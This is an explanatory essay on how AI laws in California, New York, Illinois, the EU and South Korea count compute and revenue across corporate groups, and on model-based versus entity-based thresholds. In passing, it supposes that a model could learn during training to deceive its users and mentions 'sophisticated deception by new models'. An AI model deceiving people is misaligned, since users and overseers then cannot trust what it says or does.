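# Corporate-presence tests and the reach of AI regulatory thresholds

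## Why a threshold needs a rule about corporate groups

A corporate-presence test is a legal test of whether a company is a real and separate business. The authority applying it examines the company's premises, staff, operating history and ownership. Such tests come from tax, trade, investment and competition law. They matter for AI because many AI laws apply only above a threshold of computing power, capability or revenue, and a business made up of several companies may exceed the threshold as a whole while each company stays below it. A legislator who sets a threshold therefore also has to decide when several companies count as one.

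### What the lines measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Other fields have long had such rules. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act spares small firms a burden by exempting businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from its recordkeeping duties, and the Federal Reserve concentrates on a few big banks by giving extra attention to those with at least $250 billion in assets. AI legislators want to do both. In the opening findings of *SB 53* (2025), California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), legislators wrote of tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the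 frontier".

Any such threshold is a little arbitrary. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, compare it to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which governments set even though nothing special happens at 66.

Most AI-specific thresholds so far are compute thresholds, which are based on the total number of calculations, or operations, that all the chips perform while training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, and SB 53's threshold is 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens such a total to the distance a car has traveled, as opposed to its speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so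 a run of 10^26 would keep about 530,000 of those chips busy for a week, or 53,000 for ten weeks.

Legislators like to use training compute as a measure because developers must budget for chips and can therefore estimate it before training starts, and because more compute has tended to produce more capable models. But compute is only loosely linked to danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

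For deciding what safety measures a model needs, they prefer a capability threshold, which is based on what the model can do, as shown by tests or an official designation. A test might measure how well the model finds flaws in software. The EU AI Act leaves some room for this, since its regulator may also consider benchmark results or a model's reach, such as whether it has 10,000 registered business users. But nobody knows the test result until the model exists, so a capability threshold is a poor trigger for duties about how to train it.

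A revenue threshold measures the developer instead of the model. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same figure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists compute, revenue and spending among the more common kinds of regulatory threshold. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's proposed framework for a federal law would cover developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

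Company size alone would be a poor basis for a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that generic measures of size would miss small but influential developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and would include huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. That is presumably part of why these laws pair revenue with compute.

The thresholds may soon matter to more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 24 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, and its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with 81 above 10^26. The forecast dates from April 2025 and covers models, several of which may come from the same company, so it gives only a rough idea of how many companies the thresholds will affect.

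### Companies as legal persons

A threshold has to bind a legal person, which can be a human or a company. A company holds rights and duties separately from its owners, so it has its own property and owes its own debts. The House of Lords settled this point in English law in November 1896, in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, when it refused to make Aron Salomon answer for the debts of the boot company he had founded and almost entirely owned. Company law elsewhere starts from much the same principle, and courts rarely set it aside.

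A corporate group is a set of legal persons, but the group itself is usually not a legal person. People say that a technology firm "trained a model" when one company in the group employed the researchers, another rented the chips and a third holds the rights to the model.

In a corporate group, a parent is a company that controls another company, called a subsidiary. Control usually comes from holding more than half of the shareholders' votes, but it can also come from contracts or board seats. "Affiliate" is a broader term, which SB 53 defines as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. It covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, which have the same parent but may own no shares in each other.

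A branch is an office that a company runs in another place. It can look like a subsidiary, but it has no legal personality of its own. A Delaware company and its London branch are the same legal person, so the branch's revenue and compute already belong in the company's figures without a special rule.

In a spin-off, part of a company becomes a separate company, typically when the parent moves a division into a new company and distributes the new shares to its own shareholders. The new company is a subsidiary if the parent keeps control, even if it is publicly described as a spin-off. If the parent gives up control, the new company may not be an affiliate, even if the same researchers still work in the same offices.

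### Two sister companies at 60 percent

A simplified, hypothetical law requires any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model to publish a safety plan. A holding company, H, owns all the shares in companies A and B. Company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, 60 percent of the threshold, and passes the half-trained model to B. Company B continues the training with another 6 × 10^25 operations.

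Training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 20 percent more than the threshold. But A and B each used only 60 percent of the threshold amount and H did no training, so on a literal reading none of them is required to have a safety plan.

A threshold on a single model's training should count all the compute that went into that model, whichever companies supplied it. Adding up the compute of every company that H controls would also work here, but it would fail if A and B had trained two unrelated models, each with 6 × 10^25 operations. The group's total would still be 1.2 × 10^26, but neither model would be above the line, and the group would face a duty meant for a more powerful model than any of its companies had built. Revenue is different because if A and B each earn $300 million, the group has $600 million to pay for compliance, and it makes little difference which product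 brought the money in.

Another fix is to apply the threshold to the model, so that any model trained with more than 10^26 operations needs a safety plan. This covers the jointly trained model but doesn't specify whether A, B or H has to write the plan.

The case also shows a limit to a standard argument for compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes training compute as difficult to circumvent, and Arnold and Bernardo agree. The reason is roughly that a developer who cuts compute ends up with a weaker model. That argument holds for a developer who trains less, but A and B only divided the work between two legal persons. Together they trained exactly as much as a single company would have, and lost no capability.

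Outsiders might not notice if a developer spread a training run across reporting boundaries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute rules it surveys all rely on developers' own figures, and that no regulator has an independent technical means of detecting this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws a related lesson from an earlier AI policy in New York: when firms alone decide whether a rule covers them, a great many may decide that it does not.

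A corporate group can have several companies without acting in bad faith. Groups set up subsidiaries to hold a local license or to contain the losses of a risky project, and sometimes they buy a company and keep it as a separate entity. A regulator can therefore infer very little about a group's motives from the fact that it has more than one company.

### Who owes the duty, whose figures count, whose law applies

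Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. That choice involves three questions that are easy to confuse: which company owes the duty, which companies' figures count toward the threshold, and which country's or state's law applies to the company.

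The company that owes the duty is the one that must publish the plan, report the accident and pay the fine. Under SB 53 this is the frontier developer, the person who trains the model or starts to. (Whether a law should begin with the model in the first place is a separate dispute; the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would have features of the company, such as its yearly AI research spending, trigger the duties.)

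A threshold can count figures from companies other than the one that owes the duty. SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to the developer's own when applying its $500 million threshold, so a parent with billions in sales can push a small laboratory over it. Counting the parent's revenue does not make the parent a frontier developer, so under that definition only the laboratory owes the additional duties.

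Territorial reach depends on other facts. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, and that headquarters location alone does not decide coverage. A laboratory in Toronto with no New York office could fall under the act if its model operates in New York. A holding company that trains nothing would not be a frontier developer merely because its address is in Manhattan.

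Treating jurisdiction, revenue and who owes the duty as separate questions makes it easier to see what a corporate maneuver achieves. A group that reincorporates its laboratory abroad may weaken a regulator's claim to jurisdiction, but the laboratory keeps the same affiliates, so the revenue counted toward the threshold does not change. If the group instead sells control of the laboratory to an outsider, the buyer's revenue replaces the group's in that total, and jurisdiction may not change. Moving a training run between sister companies may change only which company owes the duty.

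### The four indicators

Premises are the offices, laboratories or data centers that a company actually uses, not an address it shares with hundreds of other registered companies. Staff are the people it employs, and what matters is whether they or the parent's employees do and direct its work. Operating history is the company's record of business, with customers and accounts, from before the threshold mattered to it. Ownership means who holds the shares and votes, and so who can tell the company what to do.

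AI and chip rules already contain tests of ownership and headquarters. No AI threshold law appears to combine all four indicators, so the full corporate-presence test is still a proposal. It borrows from older fields, where authorities have been distinguishing working companies from letterbox companies for much longer.

The definition requires a business to be both "real" and "separate", and a business can be one without the other. Premises, staff and operating history are mostly evidence that a business is real, while ownership is the main evidence of whether it is separate. A subsidiary with 400 engineers, its own building and ten years of sales is plainly real, but if one parent holds all its shares, it is not separate in the sense that matters for adding up revenue. A two-week-old start-up with five independent founders in a rented room has hardly any presence, yet it may be entirely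 separate. An authority that combined the four indicators into a single score could wrongly treat the subsidiary as separate and the start-up as a front for its largest investor.

The indicators also help answer different questions. Employment records can show which company carried out a training run. Ownership bears on whose revenue to count, and premises inside a territory can help to establish that its law applies. Operating history matters most where a threshold has a look-back period, the past period over which the law measures a company's figures. SB 53 uses the preceding calendar year. A company formed this January had no revenue in that year, so if only its own figures counted, a group could put each new model in a new company that had no revenue to count.

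## Whom the AI threshold laws cover

California's SB 53 adds up the revenue of a whole corporate group, but its rule on compute mentions only the person that trains the model. A group can therefore far exceed the revenue threshold even if no single company in it clearly has to carry out the law's duties. New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions but changed a few words that matter for coverage. The EU and South Korea use different definitions.

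### California: the group's revenue, one person's compute

SB 53 has two tiers. The lower tier covers frontier developers, and a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of 10^26 operations to train a model. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The upper tier covers large frontier developers, which have over $500 million in revenue and must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident.

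According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million late in the process, among other changes, to answer the bill's opponents.

Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold whatever business it comes from, and SB 53 gives no percentage of shares at which control begins.

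SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026. SpaceX's income from launches and satellite internet counts toward the $500 million threshold, either as an affiliate's revenue if xAI is a subsidiary or as the developer's own if SpaceX absorbs xAI completely. The purchase may not have changed xAI's status, because xAI had already merged with the social network X in 2025, and X's sales alone were probably well above the threshold.

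Such a purchase also raises a question of timing, because the law counts revenue from the preceding calendar year. If a rich company buys a laboratory in March, the buyer's revenue from the previous year seems to count immediately, since the definition doesn't require the two to have been affiliates then. The laboratory's lawyers could argue the opposite. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises businesses to keep checking whether they fall within the definitions, which is sensible because a change of owner can immediately change whether they do.

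### Two affiliates and one model

Under SB 53, the model that H's sister companies A and B trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each is a frontier model, because the definition does not depend on who did the training. But neither company used the threshold amount itself, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer. The group's revenue, however high, does not change this, because a company must be a frontier developer before it can be a large frontier developer.

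A regulator could argue against the literal reading in several ways, none of them certain to work.

A and B together might count as "a person" that has used enough compute, because the singular includes the plural in the Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53 (Counsel Stack, *California Business and Professions Code § 16*). However, the code's general provisions apply only "unless the context otherwise requires" (Justia, *California Business and Professions Code Section 8*, 2012). The context here favors the companies, since legislators mentioned affiliates in the revenue rule but not in the compute rule.

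The companies could also point to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. As Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) notes, that bill defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's list of definitions doesn't include "person". There is little evidence, though, that legislators meant to leave groups out. The Assembly committee's summary of the late changes mentions a narrowing of "various definitions" but gives no reason for omitting a definition of "person".

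The rule on later training gives the regulator a different argument. The compute for a frontier model includes the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". In the ordinary case, a developer that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has reached 1.1 × 10^26 and crossed the threshold. But the rule does not specify who must have done the original run. If A's run counts as the original and B's work as the modification, B reaches 1.2 × 10^26 and is a frontier developer.

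That reading covers too much. A start-up would count as a frontier developer if it downloaded a freely available model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it with 10^22, one twenty-thousandth as much. Yet the legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to spare smaller companies. The words "the person has used" also fit badly with compute that somebody else used years earlier.

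The best argument is probably about what it means to use compute. A laboratory that trains on rented chips, as developers routinely do, has surely used the compute even though a cloud company owns the machines. If A's researchers designed the whole run and B carried out the second half on their instructions, A arguably used all 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If H planned the run and directed both companies, the same could be true of H. The outcome would then depend on who employed and directed the engineers, which is the kind of evidence gathered for a corporate-presence test. The argument fails if B has its own team and decides for itself what to do with the model it receives.

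Only the California Legislature can change the definition. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

### New York: a group can be a person

The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that spent at least $100 million on compute, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

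This change matters most for laboratories that spend heavily before they sell anything. A laboratory that buys $300 million of compute with investors' money and has no revenue would have been a large developer under the original test, but it is not one under the amended act unless it has affiliates with enough revenue.

The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repeats California's definitions of affiliate, frontier model and frontier developer almost word for word. It also defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Two sister companies that agree to train one model together fit that description quite well. As a group, A and B have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the group is a frontier developer.

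The definition doesn't require common ownership, so two unrelated laboratories that plan a joint training run might also count as one person. Common ownership alone may not be enough to make two companies one person. If A sells a half-trained model to B at a market price and takes no further interest in it, they can argue that they did not act in concert. The act's list of definitions doesn't explain that phrase or specify which member of a group should publish the report or pay the fine.

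A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million still has to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York. But the act's main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, which can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Whether a laboratory faces these penalties can therefore depend on whether its affiliates' revenue is counted.

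New York also requires large frontier developers to disclose their corporate presence and ownership. A developer must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the developer's principal place of business and all its New York offices. If the developer or its ultimate parent company is privately or closely held, the statement also lists everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the developer, or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the list covers only owners of 50 percent or more.

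The developer renews the statement every two years, and sooner after a material change or a transfer of the model's ownership. This should help the office notice a reorganization, but the information does not determine whether the act applies. Only companies that are already large frontier developers have to file, so a group that has divided itself to stay below the thresholds would have no reason to, and the office would learn nothing about its owners or offices.

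One of the act's exemptions does depend on location. It covers only accredited colleges and universities in New York State that do academic research on AI models. A university in New Jersey that trained a frontier model and made it available in New York could not use the exemption.

### Illinois: a wider definition and a deleted sentence

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026 (Illinois State Association of Counties, *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act uses the same revenue threshold and definition of affiliate as the other two states' laws. Like New York, Illinois counts a group acting in concert as a person.

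Illinois defines a frontier developer a little differently, as a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates the training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It left out California's words about what "the person has used". This makes it easier to argue that B owes the duties even without treating A and B as a group, because B trains a model whose training compute is above the threshold. A may also qualify, since it initiated the training.

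This wording again raises the problem of the start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model, which the bill's drafters briefly tried to address. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19, added two sentences about modified models. A person who originally trained a frontier model would not be a frontier developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version". The unaffiliated person would be a frontier developer only if that person met the definition with respect to the new version.

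The word "unaffiliated" would have kept a developer from using the exemption by having a sister company make the modification. This was the closest any of the three states came to a rule on affiliates for compute. But read literally, the draft would have stopped treating the original developer as a frontier developer as soon as any outsider made a modified version, even if the developer was still selling the original. Another amendment, filed two days later, deleted both sentences without explanation, and the enacted law has no replacement.

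In Illinois, large frontier developers must file disclosure statements from January 1, 2027, with much the same information about offices and owners as New York requires. They must renew the statements every year, rather than every two years as in New York, and the state publishes a list of the developers that have filed. The duties to publish a risk framework and hire an independent auditor begin in 2028.

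Opponents argued that the definition of a frontier model could cover more companies than lawmakers intended, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. In the law firm's view, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so moving headquarters elsewhere would do little to avoid them.

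### When an affiliate sells the finished model

Besides splitting the training run, a corporate group can separate training from sales. Suppose A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer in all three states. It then transfers the finished model to a sister company, C, which sells access to the public. C has not trained a model, so it is not a frontier developer under the ordinary definitions.

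A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making it available "to a third party". If C counts as a third party, A deploys the model by giving it to C and must publish a report then. If companies in the same group are not third parties to each other, A has not deployed the model, and the company that does deploy it is not a frontier developer, so neither has to publish a report. The three laws' definitions do not settle which view is right. Treating C as a third party is the simpler reading, because C is a separate legal person, and it avoids the reporting gap.

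New York and Illinois regulators could also argue that A and C are acting in concert and are therefore one person. Both states can penalize "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, and in Illinois the penalty is $1,000 a day. These provisions might apply to C, but neither law's definitions include the term "large frontier model".

All three laws exclude transfers whose main purpose is to develop the model further, so A doesn't have to publish a report when it passes a partly trained model to B, even if A and B are unrelated.

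### The EU: the company that puts the model on the market

The EU AI Act imposes its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". Article 3 defines this as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The provider may be based anywhere in the world.

When one company in a group trains a model and another sells it, the contracts and branding help determine which is the provider. If a Californian parent trains a model and offers it to European customers under its own name, the parent is the provider, even if an Irish subsidiary sends the invoices. If the Irish subsidiary commissions the model from its parent and markets it as its own, the subsidiary is the provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company is likewise the provider if it has another company develop a model and then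 places that model on the market. For a model built by a consortium, the provider is generally the coordinator.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk when the total compute used to train a model exceeds 10^25 operations. If companies A and B each supply 6 × 10^24 operations, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption applies, whichever company is the provider. This avoids the gap in California's law, because nobody has to show that any one company used all the compute.

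The Commission may designate a model below the 10^25 threshold for the stricter rules, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Under Annex XIII, which lists the criteria, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. This test depends on where the customers are established, not where the developer is. A developer would not avoid the presumption by selling through five subsidiaries with 2,000 business customers each, since all the customers have access to the same model.

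The Commission's guidelines also cover companies that modify somebody else's model. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modifier would need more than 10^25. The start-up that used 10^22 operations for fine-tuning is far below this. The EU therefore has a workable answer to a question that the American states left open, although the guidelines do not bind courts and the one-third figure is only an indication of when a modification is significant.

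A group might try to exploit the one-third rule by having many affiliates each make a small modification. The guidelines limit this by treating later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A sister company that works on the provider's instructions is presumably acting on its behalf, but this is harder to establish if the sister company makes its own decisions.

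Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, that company counts as the model's provider. A corporate group could also use this rule, by excluding the EU in the parent's license terms and selling the product through a small subsidiary. The EU would still have a provider to regulate, but one with few staff, little money, and perhaps little knowledge of how the parent trained the model.

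The provider's size also affects the maximum fine. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of "their" worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the provider is a subsidiary with €20 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, because 3 percent of its turnover is only €600,000. If the provider is a group with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

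Read literally, "their" in Article 101 refers to the provider alone. Article 99, which sets most of the act's other fines, refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that in EU competition law can include a parent and its subsidiaries. Article 101 does not use that term, and a subsidiary would certainly point this out in court. The Commission could answer that a fine meant to deter should reflect the resources of the whole business.

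A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorized representative established in the Union before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The regulator can contact this representative and ask it for documents. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

### South Korea: a representative for firms without an office

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, has a similar rule with its own thresholds. The Act applies to AI business operators, which include companies that develop AI and companies that use it to offer products or services. It also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea.

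The act's enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in the details, sets the compute threshold. Duties to identify and reduce risks over a system's lifetime apply when its cumulative training compute reaches 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California, and it meets further conditions about how advanced it is and how serious its risks are. As in the EU, the threshold is based on the compute used to train the AI, not on how much of it one company used.

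An operator with no address or place of business in Korea has to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these size thresholds in the decree: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (very roughly $700 million) in the previous year, at least 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year. The representative deals with the government on the operator's behalf, for example by submitting the results of its safety measures.

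These figures appear to cover only the operator itself, whereas the American laws add affiliates' revenue. A foreign group could therefore stay under the revenue threshold by putting its Korean service in a new subsidiary with little revenue, although a popular service would still reach the threshold of one million daily users. A foreign operator can also avoid the duty by opening an office in Korea. The act does not set a minimum size for the office, so a single rented room might be enough. The Korean government may not mind, since even a small office gives officials a local address to write to, and the operator's other duties stay the same.

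### The five laws compared

None of the five laws uses a company's staff or operating history as a test of whether it is a genuine business.

| Law | Who owes the main duties | What the law adds together | What presence matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The person who trains a model above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Affiliates' revenue; all training compute for the model, but not clearly compute from several companies when identifying the developer | No local office needed; access by California users is enough, according to Crowell & Moring |
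| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but a group acting in concert can be the person | Affiliates' revenue; compute of a group acting in concert | Model developed, deployed or operating in New York; large developers disclose offices and owners |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, with a wider definition of frontier developer | Affiliates' revenue; compute of a group acting in concert, and possibly compute from earlier developers | Large developers disclose offices and owners if they develop, deploy or operate a model in Illinois |
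| EU AI Act | The provider that places the model on the EU market | All training compute for the model; no revenue threshold; fine based on the provider's turnover | Business users established in the EU can support designation; non-EU providers generally need a representative |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The AI business operator | Cumulative training compute; apparently only the operator's own revenue and users | Lack of a Korean address or place of business, which requires larger operators to appoint a representative |

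## Whether the model, the developer or the group should be the unit

In all five laws, the heaviest duties depend mainly on the compute used to build a model or system, and the regulator then has to work out which company is responsible for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on frontier AI should instead cover large developers based on features of the developer, such as its research budget, regardless of which models it is building.

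They also reject laws that mainly regulate how people use AI. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users would struggle to notice. Such laws can also apply very broadly. Under a Texas bill they discuss, a small business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers "an individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The research has to aim at general models with reasoning or adaptability at least comparable to a typical human's. Counting planned spending is useful because a company formed in January with a $2 billion budget is covered immediately, although it spent nothing the year before. They offer the wording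 only as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another figure or count only spending on compute.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to model-based thresholds mainly because the technology changes faster than the law. In September 2024, about two weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a first version of o1, a model that reasons about a question before answering. Its performance improves with more inference compute, the compute used to run a model after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations.

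*Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing training-compute thresholds do not account for inference. It also cites four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. Besides missing a few models, regulators may lose a way to monitor and forecast progress. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), when companies relied on ever-larger training runs, regulators could track chips and energy to see which companies were advancing, and could roughly predict what the next model would be able to do.

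Even training compute is getting harder to count. Suppose a run crashes and the developer has to repeat 2 × 10^25 operations to finish a model that would otherwise have taken 9 × 10^25. If the repeated work counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. If it doesn't, the model stays below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem and others, such as whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data. They expect states to answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not another.

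Training compute is still useful. Arnold and Bernardo point out that, for any fixed amount of inference compute, models trained with more compute tend to perform better. They agree that any particular threshold will become obsolete, and want legislators to make it quick and easy to update.

A spending threshold also goes out of date, but in the opposite direction from a compute threshold. As compute gets cheaper, more developers can afford 10^26 operations, so a fixed compute threshold covers more of them. A model of any given capability also costs less to build, so a fixed spending threshold misses more of the developers that could build one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and that legislators can follow such changes more easily. That is probably true of which companies are at the frontier (in 2025 the paper counted five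 to ten in the United States), but less obviously true of how much they spend.

### Risks that belong to no single model

The second part of the argument is that some dangers come from the developer's conduct rather than from a model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Models can also be more dangerous together. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous model that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker one that does. Assessing each model alone could miss the risk of combining them.

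Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than medicine, since developers keep changing systems that millions of people already use. American law regulates many financial firms as entities because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines mostly one product at a time, and a pill that has already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later.

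The comparison with banking is reasonable, but it leaves out licensing, which makes banks easier to supervise. A bank normally needs official permission before it opens, so the authorities know which companies they supervise. None of the three American AI laws requires a license to train a model, so regulators first have to find the developers.

Regulating the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Under a model-based law, a developer that adjusts an old model may have to decide whether the result is new enough to require another report. Under the approach Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, the developer could report on all its systems at regular intervals, and between those reports whenever it made a decision likely to add substantial capability or risk.

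All this is a good argument for company-wide duties but a weaker one for a company-based trigger, because a law can combine a model-based trigger with company-wide duties. For example, a developer that trains one model with more than 10^26 operations could be required to report on its security, its staff vetting and every other model it runs. The paper suggests such a design as a possible intermediate step, though one that keeps the drawbacks of measuring compute.

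Triggers that combine model and developer criteria are already common. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, and the framework from Anthropic (2026) applies a revenue or spending test to developers of models above 10^25 operations. Anthropic's proposed duties extend beyond the models that meet the compute threshold, since a covered developer would publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally.

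Company-wide duties would be hard to check at first. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside assessments in January 2026 mostly tested what models could do. It found no explicit outside assessment of any frontier company's safety and security culture.

### Small laboratories and large companies

A trigger based on company size rests on the assumption that the most dangerous work happens at the companies that spend the most. A laboratory that spends $300 million a year and trains one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under California law, but would fall below a $1 billion spending threshold.

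Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than any other. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate models that are well behind the frontier but may one day be able to help someone make a biological weapon. They reply that the leading developers will still pose risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception by new models, and will need their own rules. That seems correct, but it also means their trigger can't be the only one if the aim is to cover every model that could cause a catastrophe.

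*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in its chapter on scoping, says the choice of threshold should depend on the law's purpose. It describes four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (its head count, for example), the model's cost, the model's properties, and the model's impact on the public. If legislators want to spare start-ups, they can use head count or revenue. If they are worried about misuse, test results fit better, and if they fear widespread disruption, they can count users.

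The chapter then adds three practical checks: how early anyone can know the figure, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. No threshold easily passes all three. The number of users is a suitable measure when the concern is disruption, but nobody knows it until after release, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may never know it. Compute is known earlier, but outsiders may have to monitor the developer's chip use to verify it. The working group would use compute, if at all, as an initial filter.

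The chapter warns against generic measures of company size, meaning customary ones that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, such as head count, by which even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can look small. That warning doesn't apply to spending on frontier research. A supermarket chain with 300,000 employees and a customer-service chatbot would spend nowhere near $1 billion on it. The objection that size thresholds include harmless companies is therefore much stronger against head count or total revenue than against Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger. Their trigger would still cover a company that spent $2 billion on general models and produced only mediocre ones, but that may be acceptable if the duty is mainly to report.

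The objection about small developers applies in full, and the chapter's example of DeepSeek illustrates it.

### Whether a company is easier to rearrange than a training run

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that developers could exploit the unsettled questions about how to count compute to keep a model just below the threshold. Spending can also be counted in different ways. A developer that buys $3 billion of chips and expects them to last five years could count $3 billion of spending this year or $600 million in each of the five years. The first method puts it above a $1 billion threshold for one year, and the second might never do so. If an engineer works on both a language model and an advertising system, someone has to divide the salary between them. The sample definition doesn't specify how to handle either case.

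Anthropic's proposal has a similar difficulty because it counts only revenue derived from AI. A search company would have to decide how much of its advertising income comes from AI. SB 53 avoids this question by counting all revenue, but it therefore also counts income unrelated to AI.

A group can also divide its spending among companies. Suppose a parent has three subsidiaries and each spends $400 million on frontier research. The group has spent $1.2 billion, but each subsidiary is well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording contains no rule for combining the subsidiaries' spending. A regulator might argue that the parent spent the money by providing it, but the subsidiaries would answer that they hired the researchers and paid the bills.

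The paper anticipates such "corporate engineering" and replies that courts and regulators have dealt with it before. It lists four methods:

- veil piercing, which makes owners answer for a company's debts;
- substantive consolidation, which pools the assets and debts of related companies in a bankruptcy;
- the integrated enterprise test, which treats nominally separate companies as one employer;
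- the common control tests of banking regulation.

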